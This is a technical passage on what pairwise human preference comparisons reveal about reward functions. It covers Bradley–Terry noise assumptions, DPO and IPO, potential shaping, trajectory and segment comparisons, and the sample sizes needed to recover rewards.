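Errors provide cardinal information only if their rate depends on the reward gap in a known way. Consider an annotator who picks the worse option on a fixed 10% of questions, however large the gap. Her answers show only the order of the options, just as noise-free ones do. If she picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 still gives a gap of 2.2 for each pair. It also predicts that she picks A over C 98.8% of the time, when the real figure is 90%. Without comparisons between A and C, the data cannot show that the gaps are spurious.

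Adding random answers to logistic noise is less harmful. The link that Christiano and colleagues used, with its 10% of random answers, still rises at every gap, so it has an inverse:

r(a) − r(b) = log((p − 0.05)/(0.95 − p)).

If 10% of answers are uniformly random, win rates of 70% and 80% give reward gaps of 0.96 and 1.61, and A should beat C 88.6% of the time. Knox and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain why they chose 10%. In some of their own experiments, Knox and colleagues fitted the rate to their data. With only three options, the comparison of A with C can determine this rate, but then no comparison is left to test the model.

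If the link reaches 0 or 1 at a finite gap, comparing two options directly can't measure gaps larger than that. Suppose the probability of choosing the better option rises in a straight line from 50% at a gap of 0 to 100% at a gap of 1, and stays there. An option that always wins could then be ahead by 1 or by 50. Comparisons with options in between can determine the size of the lead. If A, B and C have rewards of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, A always beats C, but A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Each 80% implies a gap of 0.6, so A leads C by 1.2. If the options form two clusters at least 1 apart, the answers determine the gaps within each cluster but give only a lower limit for the distance between the clusters.

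Comparisons with a third option can also reveal gaps too small to notice directly. Suppose people choose at random when two rewards differ by less than 0.5, and the link is strictly increasing beyond that. Two summaries with rewards of 1.1 and 1.0 tie with each other, but the better one beats a summary with a reward of 0 slightly more often. Adding intermediate options doesn't help in this way when comparisons are noise-free. However many lie between A and C, the better option at each step always wins, so the comparisons can't measure the size of the step.

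Skalse and colleagues stress that their theorems on Bradley–Terry comparisons depend heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information. Knox and colleagues go further, calling reliance on Boltzmann noise "an undesirable crutch", since the noise is often meant to represent human error. Their criticism is fair, because estimates of the gaps between rewards are only as reliable as the assumed link between those gaps and choice probabilities. Recovering the order of the options requires only the much weaker assumption that people choose the better option more than half the time.

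### What happens as the noise disappears

Unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons determine every reward gap at any finite β, but only the order of the rewards when there is no noise. In practice the change is gradual, because the mistakes that reveal the size of a gap become rarer as β grows. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, people in the gamble would choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons with r_win at 11, and once in 8,100 with r_win at 9. Few datasets would contain even one of these mistakes.

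A finite dataset can therefore lack mistakes even when the underlying preferences are noisy. Suppose A wins all n comparisons with B. If d is A's reward minus B's, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of these answers is −n log(1 + e^(−βd)). This rises towards zero as d grows but never reaches it, so a larger gap always fits better and no finite estimate is best. Hamilton and colleagues give a condition, due to Lester Ford, that guarantees a finite best estimate for any number of options. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other group.

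A common remedy is to penalise large rewards during fitting. This gives a finite estimate, but when A always wins, the estimated reward gap depends on the strength of the penalty.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show how an infinite reward gap affects a language model trained with a KL penalty. Take two responses that the reference model produces equally often. After optimal training, the model gives the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d is the reward gap and τ is the strength of the penalty. If people prefer the better response 80% of the time, then with β = 1 the gap is 1.39, and the model gives that response 80% of the time at τ = 1 and 53% at τ = 10. If people always prefer it, the gap is infinite and the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the reference, because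 the model never gives the other response at any value of τ.

Answers can also be unanimous by chance. When the true preference is 80%, five answers will all favour the better response about a third of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO is especially vulnerable to this problem because it has no separate reward model. In the usual two-stage method, the reward model tends to underfit such data, partly because developers regularise it, and this keeps the reward gaps finite.

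Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning against a response drawn from the training distribution. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the model moves from the reference model. If the training distribution also treats the two responses equally, then at τ = 1 the optimal model gives the better response 57% of the time when people prefer it 80% of the time, and 62% when they always prefer it. On simple test problems with a few actions, IPO did better than DPO.

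IPO avoids infinite rewards by not estimating rewards. It needs no link function because its target is a win rate, which people's answers measure directly. However, it ignores differences in size between improvements that always win, so in this respect it uses no more information than noise-free comparisons provide.

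## What do comparisons between sequences of actions determine?

Rewards belong to single steps, but people usually compare whole sequences of steps. Suppose their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the return of each sequence in place of a single option's reward, and that β and the discount factor γ are known. Unlimited answers then determine the difference in return between any two sequences people compare. How narrowly those differences constrain the rewards of single steps depends on which sequences people are allowed to compare.

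Suppose a task has a start state, a middle state and a goal state, and ends at the goal. The agent can go from the start to the middle for a reward of 1 and then to the goal for a reward of 2, or it can take a shortcut from the start to the goal for a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the long route has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the shortcut has a return of 2, so the long route is better by 0.8.

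### Segments of any length

Skalse and colleagues first let people compare every pair of segments that can occur, whatever their lengths. This includes the empty segment, which has no steps and a return of zero. If p is the probability that someone chooses a single step over the empty segment, the step's reward is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

With β = 1, people choose the first step of the long route over the empty segment 73.1% of the time, and the second step 88.1% of the time. They would choose a step with a reward of −1 only 26.9% of the time, so their choices reveal the sign of a step's reward as well as its size. By Theorem 3.8, such comparisons determine the reward function except on impossible steps, such as a jump from the goal back to the start, which no segment contains. They also fix the constant that comparisons of single options leave undetermined, because the empty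 segment always has a reward of zero.

The result still holds if people compare a segment with the same segment plus one more step, instead of answering the odd question of whether one move is better than no move at all. The first step of the long route has a return of 1 and the whole route has a return of 2.8. The difference of 1.8 is γ times the second step's reward, so that reward is 2. This works for any step that can follow another one. Comparing the remaining steps with these, one at a time, gives their rewards too, so segments of one and two steps are enough.

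These comparisons also determine the discount factor, if it is unknown. Once we know the rewards of the single steps, we can calculate γ from the long route's return of 1 + 2γ. This requires only a step with a non-zero reward that can come second. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of the theorem to how flexible the permitted comparisons are, and the comparisons in most real datasets are much less flexible.

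### Complete trajectories

Now suppose people compare only complete trajectories from a starting state. The exact return of each trajectory would give more information than these comparisons, so we start with that case. By Theorem 3.7, exact returns determine the reward function up to potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state, and up to any change in the reward for steps the agent can never reach.

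In the example, give the middle state a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0. The rewards along the long route become

- start to middle: 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 5.5
- middle to goal: 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −3

The return is 5.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 2.8, as before. The shortcut keeps its reward of 2 because the states at both ends have a potential of zero. Each route's return is therefore the same under both reward functions. The earlier proof for lotteries also shows that only shaping can do this. In that proof, a state's potential is the return from that state onward under the old rewards minus the return under the new ones. For the middle state, that is 2 − (−3) = 5.

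Comparisons give slightly less information than exact scores. They determine the differences between trajectories' returns but not the returns themselves, so all the returns could be higher or lower by the same amount. This corresponds to giving every starting state the same potential, whatever its value. By Theorem 3.9, Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function up to potential shaping with the same potential at all starting states and any change to the rewards of unreachable steps. If the start has a potential of 1 and the middle still has 5, the long route's rewards are 4.5 and −3 and the shortcut's is 1. The returns fall to 1.8 and 1, and people still choose the long route 69.0% of the time.

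Comparing single steps would reveal the difference. People would choose the long route's second step over its first step 73.1% of the time under the original rewards, but about 0.02% of the time under rewards of 5.5 and −3.

The potential has to be the same at all starting states only because people compare trajectories that start in different states. If they compare only trajectories that start in the same state, the potential can differ between starting states. This is usual with language models, where the prompt is the starting state and people compare responses to the same prompt. Like the separate shift for each prompt described earlier, these differences in potential don't affect the choice of policy.

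Unreachable steps include some possible steps as well as all impossible ones. Suppose the task also has a side room that no route from the start leads into. Moves inside the room are possible, so people could compare segments there, and Theorem 3.8 would apply to them. But no complete trajectory enters the room, so comparisons of complete trajectories leave its rewards arbitrary. These arbitrary rewards matter only if someone later uses the reward function in a changed environment where the agent can enter the room.

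Comparisons of trajectories reveal how an action's reward depends on the state it leads to. In the earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes, people comparing the two outcomes would prefer the first if the rewards are 4 and 0, and be indifferent if they are 2 and 2.

### Why this ambiguity leaves the best policy alone

The remaining changes lower the return of every trajectory by the same k, so they also lower the expected return of every policy by k. Lang and colleagues conclude that when answers are Boltzmann-rational, comparing trajectories determines the optimal policy, though not necessarily the reward function. These comparisons also determine the whole ranking of policies. When actions have uncertain results, noise-free comparisons of the same trajectories are not guaranteed to determine the optimal policy or the ranking.

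The learner doesn't need to know the discount factor here either. Suppose it wrongly takes γ to be 0.5 and learns rewards of 1 and 3.6 for the long route and 2 for the shortcut. The returns are still 2.8 and 2, so the learner ranks the routes correctly, as long as it also uses 0.5 to train the agent.

The learned rewards can still mislead anyone who reads them step by step. The move from the middle to the goal has a learned reward of −3, so it looks like a mistake, although it is the only way to finish from there.

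Assumptions about the form of the reward can remove some of this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider reward functions that depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. Suppose the agent has a third action at the start, which leads to the middle or the goal with equal probability. Shaping with a potential of 5 at the middle would add 4.5 to that action's reward when it leads to the middle and nothing when it leads to the goal, so the reward would depend on the next state. The middle must therefore have the same potential as the goal, which is zero, and shaping can only subtract the same k from every step that leaves the start. In a deterministic task, the assumption removes no ambiguity because the state and action determine the next state, so any potential is still allowed.

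### Segments of equal length

Many datasets contain only clips of one fixed length, a case that Knox and colleagues study. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises both returns in such a comparison equally, with or without discounting, so the answers can't determine c.

In the earlier grid world, where each step has a reward of −1, every three-step segment that doesn't continue past the goal has a return of −3, whether it heads towards the goal or away from it. People who judge by return are indifferent between these segments, so their answers fit a reward of +1 per step as well as they fit −1, even though +1 makes the agent avoid the goal.

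Knox and colleagues point out that the constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, as they do in tasks that never end or always stop after a fixed number of steps. They suspect that this partly explains why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length. Others settle the constant by normalising the learned rewards or penalising large ones. Knox and colleagues complain that papers using these conventions don't discuss what they assume about the person's real preferences. These assumptions matter because in the grid world, for example, shifting the rewards to a mean of zero would give every step a reward of 0 and make all policies equally good.

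Could equal-length comparisons miss anything besides a constant? Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on segment length as an open question, but there is a short answer for one important case. Suppose the task never ends, γ is known and below 1, and people compare all n-step segments that can occur. Let D(x) be a change to the reward of each step x that leaves every answer the same. The discounted sum of D over any n consecutive steps must then equal some fixed number K. Take n + 1 consecutive steps, x₀ to xₙ. The first n of them and the last n of them both have a discounted sum of K, and combining the two equations gives

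D(x₀) = (1 − γ)K + γⁿD(xₙ).

The constant d = (1 − γ)K/(1 − γⁿ) satisfies this equation when we put it in place of both D(x₀) and D(xₙ). Subtracting one version from the other gives

D(x₀) − d = γⁿ(D(xₙ) − d).

So the distance between D and d at any step is γⁿ times the distance n steps later. We can make n as large as we like along an endless trajectory, and D takes only finitely many values, so the distance at the first step must be zero. D therefore equals d at every possible step.

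In this case, the comparisons determine the rewards of possible steps up to an additive constant, which can't change the ranking of policies in a discounted task that never ends. Equal-length clips therefore determine the step rewards more fully than complete trajectories do, because they rule out all potential shaping except the kind that adds the same constant to every possible step.

The reward is harder to identify in tasks that end, and the constant is only one of the problems. In the three-state example, the long route is the only two-step segment that stops at the goal. If the dataset leaves out the time after the task ends, the long route can't be compared with any other two-step segment, so two-step comparisons provide no information about the reward.

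### Letting one segment finish early

Knox and colleagues propose including the time after a task ends, which they call a stopgap. They treat a finished task as a state the agent never leaves, set the reward there to zero, and add segments in which the task finishes before the last step.

In the grid world, suppose one three-step segment wanders the whole time, while another reaches the goal on its first step and spends the next two in the finished state. If the reward is −1 for each step before the end, the returns are −3 and −1, so with β = 1 people choose the early finisher 88.1% of the time. If the reward is +1, the returns are 3 and 1, and people choose it 11.9% of the time. Adding c to the reward for every step before the end changes the gap between the returns by 2c, so people's choices determine c.

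The effect was large in experiments. Knox and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare three-step drives by a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for most moves. The researchers then fitted a reward function to the answers using the Bradley–Terry model over summed rewards, computed the best policy for it, and scored that policy under the true rewards, on a scale where 1 was optimal and 0 was equivalent to moving at random.

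In the first round of data, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the end, so the answers gave no information about the basic penalty for a move. Training on those 1,437 preferences gave a score of −12.7. Knox and colleagues then collected more pairs specifically to help this model, including some with a segment that finished early. Training on the full set of 1,812 preferences gave a near-optimal policy, which they define as one scoring above 0.9. When they removed only the pairs with a segment that finished early, the score fell back to −12.7.

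That last comparison is good evidence that the early finishers caused the difference, because the other new pairs stayed in the dataset. A score can fall so far below random because a van that never stops driving loses 1 on every move, which adds up to −1,000 at the discount factor of 0.999 that Knox and colleagues used in their evaluation. In 100 randomly generated grid tasks with simulated preferences, performance was also worse when the data lacked early finishers. A model that assumes people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones, scored 0.999 on both sets of van data that lacked early finishers.

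The remedy assumes that people give no value to the time after a task ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since finishing might free the agent for other useful work. Suppose people value each step in the finished state at 0.5. In the grid world, they then value the segment that finishes early at −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is 3 more than the segment that wanders. A learner that fixes the finished state at zero must attribute that gap to the ordinary steps alone, so it infers a reward of −1.5 per step instead of −1. In a task where failing carries only a small penalty, this exaggerated step penalty could make failing at once look better than a slow success.

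### The discount factor

One-step comparisons can't determine the discount factor, and the three-state task shows why this can matter. The long route has a return of 1 + 2γ and the shortcut has a return of 2, so the long route is better if γ is above 0.5. A learner could have all three rewards exactly right and still take the shortcut if it assumed a γ of 0.4 when the true value was 0.9. Knox and colleagues conclude that one-step preferences need to come with a discount factor.

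They also note that the best-known language models trained on preferences are trained on comparisons between one-step segments, where each step is a whole response. If the task ends with that response, neither the discount factor nor the constant can affect which response is best. Both could matter in a conversation of several turns, where the model's behaviour affects the number of turns.

### Do the two papers disagree?

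Skalse and colleagues find that Bradley–Terry comparisons of either segments or trajectories are enough to compute an optimal policy. Knox and colleagues prove that the same preference model is not generally identifiable. Both results hold because they concern different questions and different data.

Part of the explanation is that the papers use different definitions and treat the discount factor differently, as described earlier. For example, Skalse and colleagues count potential shaping as ambiguity, but it isn't a failure by Knox and colleagues' standard because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

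Most of the apparent conflict comes from which comparisons are permitted. The next table gives three reward functions for the three-state task, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Each lists the rewards for start to middle, middle to goal, and the shortcut, in that order. Single-step comparisons here cover only these three steps, not any time after the goal.

| Rewards | Second step of long route chosen over first | Long route chosen over shortcut | Best route |
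|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 73.1% | 69.0% | Long route |
| 5.5, −3, 2 | 0.02% | 69.0% | Long route |
| 0, 1, 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% | Shortcut |

Comparing trajectories can't distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones of 5.5, −3 and 2, but both favour the long route. The rewards 0, 1 and 1 are each lower than the originals by 1, so single-step comparisons can't tell the two sets apart, even though the lower rewards favour the shortcut. Each kind of comparison therefore rules out rewards that the other allows, and together they determine all three rewards. Single-step comparisons determine the rewards up to an added constant c, which makes the gap between the routes 0.8 + 0.9c. The observed gap is 0.8, so c must be zero.

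Knox and colleagues note that their remedy is already part of the setup of Skalse and colleagues, which gives terminal states a reward of zero and lets every trajectory run forever. An episode that finishes early is therefore followed by endless zero rewards. If a developer's clips all have the same length and determine the rewards up to a constant, the developer could get the same benefit by also asking people to compare whole episodes of different lengths.

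## Which comparisons are needed, and how many?

A set of 1,000 summaries contains 499,500 pairs, too many to pay people to compare. A comparison graph helps show which pairs matter. Each point is an option (here, a summary), and an edge joins two points if people compare those options. The graph is connected if its edges link every option to every other, either directly or through other options.

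If the link function is known and strictly increasing, exact answer probabilities on a connected comparison graph determine all the rewards up to one constant. Each edge's answer probability gives the reward gap between the two options it joins, and adding these gaps along a path gives the gap between the options at its ends. If the graph splits into separate components, adding a constant to every reward in one component changes none of the gaps people judged, so the rewards are determined only up to a separate constant for each component.

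A connected graph on 1,000 summaries needs only 999 edges. Any further edge closes a loop and so provides a test of the assumed link, as the comparison of A with C did earlier. If the graph is not connected, items in different components can't be ranked against each other, however much data is collected, as Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. Comparing only responses to the same prompt therefore leaves each prompt's rewards free to shift separately, as described earlier.

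Noise-free answers require more edges. If A beats B and C beats B, the graph is connected, but A could be better or worse than C. To recover the full ranking when no options tie, people must compare every pair of neighbours in the ranking, and nobody knows those pairs in advance.

### The same test for sequences

For sequences, the comparisons form a matrix M with one row per comparison and one column per kind of step. Each entry is the step's discounted count in one segment minus its discounted count in the other. If r is the vector of step rewards, the product Mr gives the differences in return. Two reward functions therefore give the same answers exactly when M multiplied by their difference is zero. The number of independent ways to change the rewards without changing the answers is the number of columns minus the rank of M. A subset of the permitted comparisons determines as much as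 the full set exactly when its matrix has the same rank.

The three-state task from the previous section has three columns, for start to middle, middle to goal, and the shortcut. With γ = 0.9, three possible comparisons have these rows:

- long route against shortcut: (1, 0.9, −1)
- second step of the long route against its first: (−1, 1, 0)
- shortcut against the first step of the long route: (−1, 0, 1)

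The top row has rank 1, so it allows two independent changes to the rewards, which correspond to the potentials of the start and the middle. The other two rows have rank 2 and allow only adding a constant. All three rows together have rank 3, which is why combining the two kinds of comparison determined every reward.

Comparisons of single options are a special case in which each row has one 1 and one −1. The rank is then the number of options minus the number of components. If the reward is linear in known features, the rows are feature differences, and the rank must equal the number of features.

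### When a finite dataset gives a finite answer

With real answers instead of exact probabilities, a connected graph is not enough. The answers must also meet Ford's condition from earlier, which Zermelo proved too: however we split the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other at least once. This condition is both necessary and sufficient for a finite and unique estimate (up to the usual constant), as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains.

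Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate when the items split into two groups and one group wins every comparison against the other. Adding the same positive amount to every reward in the winning group leaves the odds within each group unchanged but makes every observed result between the groups more likely, so any finite estimate can be improved.

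Another way to check the condition is to draw a graph with an arrow from each winner to the option it beat. The condition holds exactly when the arrows provide a route from every option to every other. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B have won all their comparisons with C and D. The comparison graph is connected, but no arrows lead from C or D to A or B, so there is no finite estimate. A single win for C over B would make the estimate finite. The condition can hold even when no two options have beaten each other. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, all three get the same reward.

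Researchers can check this condition only after collecting the answers, so it helps to know how likely it is to fail. A connected graph satisfies it if each option in every compared pair has beaten the other at least once. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that the chance of some pair producing only one result is at most n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))ᴸ, where n is the number of options, L is the number of answers per compared pair, and κ is the odds that the best option beats the worst. For ten options with a reward gap of 2 between the best and worst at β = 1, 72 answers per pair bring the bound below 1%. With a gap of 5, it takes about 1,360. Fewer answers may be enough, since the condition can hold even if some pairs have produced only one result.

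If the condition fails, one can alter the data slightly. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) transforms the win counts so that the estimate is always finite. The estimate then depends on the size of the alteration, just as it would depend on the strength of a penalty on large rewards. If A has beaten B 20 times out of 20, adding half a win to each side gives a gap of 3.7, and adding a tenth of a win gives 5.3. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) instead uses graph theory to analyse such datasets without requiring every estimate to be finite.

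### The cost of large gaps

At β = 1, people in the earlier gamble almost never choose safety over winning. It would therefore take roughly 50,000 direct comparisons of the two to tell a reward gap of 9 from a gap of 11, with about a 5% chance of error either way.

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, one answer provides p(1 − p) units of information about the reward gap between two options, where p is the probability that the better option wins. After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

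| Gap | One upset in | Information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 149 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 0.00012 | 810,000 |
| 11 | 60,000 | 0.000017 | 6.0 million |

Bong and Rinaldo apply the same quantity to whole graphs by weighting each edge by its p(1 − p), so a graph whose parts are linked only by lopsided comparisons counts as barely connected. For d options and n answers, they prove that the Zermelo–Ford condition fails with probability at most 2/√d if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted graph's Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of connectivity, is at least 2 log(d)/n.

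Intermediate options reduce the number of answers needed to measure a large reward gap. Measuring a gap of 10 directly takes about 2.2 million answers for a standard error of 0.1. Nine intermediate options spaced 1 apart divide the gap into ten links, and measuring each link takes about 51,000 answers in total for the same standard error, even though the links' errors add up. Spacing the options too closely raises the total again, because there are more errors to add. Twenty links of 0.5 need about 170,000 answers, while four links of 2.5 need about 23,000. The best spacing is about 2.4, where the better option wins 92% of the time.

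The same trade-off appears when the reward is linear in known features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies classical experimental design to reward models, concludes that an ideal comparison has a large difference in features and a large p(1 − p). These aims conflict because a large difference usually makes the answer predictable. With a single feature of weight 1, a difference of x provides x²p(1 − p) units of information about the weight, which is 0.20 at x = 1, 0.44 at x = 2.4 and 0.17 at x = 5.

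The best comparisons depend on the rewards, which are unknown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field from a statistical perspective, therefore describes choosing comparisons as a sequential design problem, where each new comparison depends on the answers so far. The choice can include which annotator to ask.

When two options have nearly equal rewards, measuring the gap between them to a fixed accuracy takes relatively few answers, but finding out which is better takes many. At a gap of 0.1, a majority vote needs about 1,100 answers to be right 95% of the time. At a gap of 2, a majority of three answers is right 96% of the time.

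### Recovering every reward in a task

In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how many comparisons it takes to recover the rewards of a whole task. The task has S states, A actions and H stages, and each state–action pair can have a different reward at each stage. People compare complete trajectories by their undiscounted return.

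The goal is to find the true reward function's equivalence class, which contains every reward function that gives the same answers for all pairs of trajectories, including pairs nobody was asked to compare. Drago and colleagues call this class the compatible reward set. A set of comparisons is sufficient if its answers narrow the possible reward functions to exactly this set. They need to assume that people value a trajectory by adding up the rewards of its steps. If each trajectory could have any value, every trajectory would have to appear in some comparison, and a task with 20 state–action pairs and 10 stages has about ten trillion trajectories.

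A comparison can isolate a single stage h if the two trajectories differ only there. Their rewards match at every other stage, so the answer depends only on the two state–action pairs at stage h. This requires being able to assemble any trajectory, including ones the environment might never produce. Comparing such trajectories also removes potential shaping from the ambiguity, because a change in reward at one stage no longer has to cancel at the next. With Bradley–Terry answers, the only remaining ambiguity is one additive constant per stage.

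If a labeller could report exact probabilities, H(SA − 1) questions would be enough, and some tasks need that many. This is the connected-graph result applied to each stage, with SA points and SA − 1 edges.

Noise-free answers require more. Drago and colleagues prove two lower bounds for the hardest tasks:

- If the learner chooses all the questions in advance, it needs at least H·SA(SA − 1)/2, which is every pair at every stage.
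- If each question can depend on earlier answers, it needs a number of order H·SA·log₂(SA), because finding the order of SA items is a sorting problem.

With 20 state–action pairs and 10 stages, a learner needs 190 questions if each answer gives an exact preference probability. If each answer gives only a noise-free preference, the learner needs 1,900 questions when all of them are chosen in advance, and about 860, up to a constant factor, when each question can depend on earlier answers.

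Even these bounds may be too low, since they count only the questions needed to order the options within each stage. Suppose the first stage offers rewards of 0 or 2, and the second offers 0 or x. The order within each stage is the same whether x is 1 or 3. But taking 2 and then 0 beats taking 0 and then x if x is 1, and loses if x is 3, so a sufficient set of questions must also include one that compares the stages.

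Drago and colleagues prove that a learner can't count on the error staying small if it skips a few noise-free questions. If one question is removed from a set with no superfluous questions, then in some task the two trajectories it compares are neighbours in the ranking, so no other answer reveals their order. Of the reward functions still consistent with the answers, one can then put nearly all the reward on the first trajectory, and another can put nearly all of it on the second.

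The paper gives the resulting error as R_max, the top of the reward range, which starts at 0. But it defines error as the distance to the nearest compatible reward function, so the error should be R_max/2. A nearly constant function with values around R_max/2 can have the correct order, and it is never more than about R_max/2 from any other reward function in the range. The conclusion still holds, because one missing question is enough to cause an error of about R_max/2.

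### Why similar options make good questions

With ordinary Bradley–Terry answers, the learner has to estimate each preference probability p by repeating the question, so some sufficient sets are better than others. Drago and colleagues call a smallest sufficient set a query basis. Its index V is the lowest value of p(1 − p) among its questions, which is at most 1/4.

They analyse chains, in which each state–action pair is compared with the next. The number of answers that guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, is of order

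S⁴A⁴H·log(1/δ)/(ε²V²),

ignoring logarithmic factors and provided the rewards are not too large. The best chain arranges the state–action pairs by reward and compares neighbours. If the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, this chain has only gaps of 1 and an index of 0.197. A chain that goes from 0 to 3, then to 1, then to 2, includes a gap of 3 and has an index of 0.045, which makes the bound 19 times as large. The true penalty is probably smaller. The proof uses an inequality that ignores how little lopsided answers vary, whereas the Fisher information suggests that the number of answers grows with 1/V, which would make it about four times as large.

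Drago and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the most similar pairs make the best questions, and suggest that this may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. Their result is consistent with the best spacing of 2.4 found above, which assumed we could choose how many intermediate options to use. Here, every state–action pair needs a reward, so the number of links is fixed and shortening them doesn't add more.

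Since the learner doesn't know the best chain at first, the algorithm searches for it. It starts with all pairs at a stage and queries each remaining pair once per round, keeping upper and lower bounds on each pair's p(1 − p). It drops a pair when every basis containing it has a lower index, even under optimistic estimates, than the best basis has under pessimistic ones. When the optimistic and pessimistic indices are within a factor of 1 + λ, it stops searching and repeats the queries in the chosen basis until the rewards are accurate enough. With a suitable λ, the learner needs as many answers, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as if it had known the best chain from the start.

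Drago and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated answers on random five-stage tasks with three, five or seven states and the same number of actions as states. The learned rewards led to almost optimal policies. In the tasks with three states and rewards up to 5, the optimal policy had an average value of 17.88, and the policy from the learned reward reached 17.85 even with ε set to 7.5. The actual errors were much smaller than ε because the algorithm chooses the number of answers to cover the worst case.

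With three states and λ = 0.1, the search took an average of 4,300 rounds for rewards up to 1, and 191,250 rounds for rewards up to 5. Each round includes at least eight questions per stage, so the search with larger rewards needed at least 1.5 million answers per stage. Setting λ to 1 reduced the 191,250 rounds to 4,560 and found bases with almost the same index. Finding the best chain is therefore rarely worth the effort, and even the shorter search would require too many answers from human annotators.

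Someone who only wants the best k options doesn't need to rank them all. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) shows that the data only have to rule out the possibility that an option outside the top k is better than one in it. With ten options and k = 1, that involves 9 of the 45 pairs. The paper's algorithm learns how to divide comparisons among the pairs, and it uses the fewest possible on average in the limit where the permitted chance of error goes to zero.

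### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A learned reward can predict people's answers perfectly without having the right weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat predicting answers and recovering weights as separate goals, for rewards that are linear in m known features with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They also distinguish passive learning, where the pairs come from some unknown distribution, from active learning, where the learner chooses the pairs.

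Passive learning from noise-free answers is enough for prediction. To predict all but a fraction ε of new answers from the same distribution, with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε answers.

The same data may contain no information about the weights. Suppose that in every pair, one summary is both more accurate and briefer than the other. That summary wins whatever the weights are, so a learner can predict every answer without learning how much accuracy matters compared with brevity. Ge and colleagues use a dataset of this kind to prove that no passive algorithm can always recover the weights from noise-free answers.

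Noise reverses both results in some cases. If the link is known, win rates on these one-sided pairs determine the weights. For example, suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6, brevity has a weight of 0.4, and β = 1. A summary that leads by 0.4 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity wins 57.9% of the time, while one that leads by 0.2 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity wins 57.0%. Ge and colleagues extend a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao to show that the error in the weights falls in proportion to √((m + log(1/δ))/n) after n answers, as long as the feature differences vary enough in every direction. This requirement is stricter than the rank condition because the weights are hard to estimate in a direction where the options barely differ.

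Prediction, on the other hand, becomes harder with noise. Ge and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's true preference, not her next noisy answer. If the data consist of near-ties, the answers are almost random, and the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with 1/ε. They recover an efficient guarantee by assuming that the options are spread out enough for near-ties to be rare.

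Active learning solves the problem of one-sided pairs. Without noise, each question can halve the range of possible weights. For example, the reader with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity prefers one extra point of accuracy to one of brevity, which shows that her accuracy weight is above 0.5. She prefers three points of brevity to one of accuracy, so the weight is below 0.75. She also prefers five points of brevity to three of accuracy, so it is below 0.625. For m features, active learning needs on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions, where ε is now the permitted error in the weights.

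With noisy answers, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The number of repeats is of order 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)) is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are just within the permitted error. For two features and ε = 0.05, p₀ is 51.2% and this factor is about 6,400. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the factor grows in proportion to m/ε². As ε shrinks, the number of comparisons therefore grows at least as fast with chosen questions as with passive data whose features vary in every direction. The main advantage of choosing the questions is that the learner can make sure the features vary this way.

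Ge and colleagues assume that the learner can construct an option with any features, much as Drago and colleagues assume that it can assemble any trajectory. For text, this would mean writing two responses whose features differ in a prescribed way, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge is challenging.

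## What is lost when the form of the noise is unknown?

Turning win rates into reward gaps requires a known link function. Nobody directly observes the noise in people's judgements, so any choice of link is partly a guess. The less we assume about the noise, the less we can infer about rewards from win rates. With no assumptions, we can't even infer which of two options has the higher reward.

### One unknown link for every pair

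Suppose the same strictly increasing link applies to every pair, but nobody knows its shape. A higher win rate still means a larger gap in reward, so unlimited answers determine the order of the options and the order of the gaps, but on a finite set of options they don't determine the sizes of the gaps.

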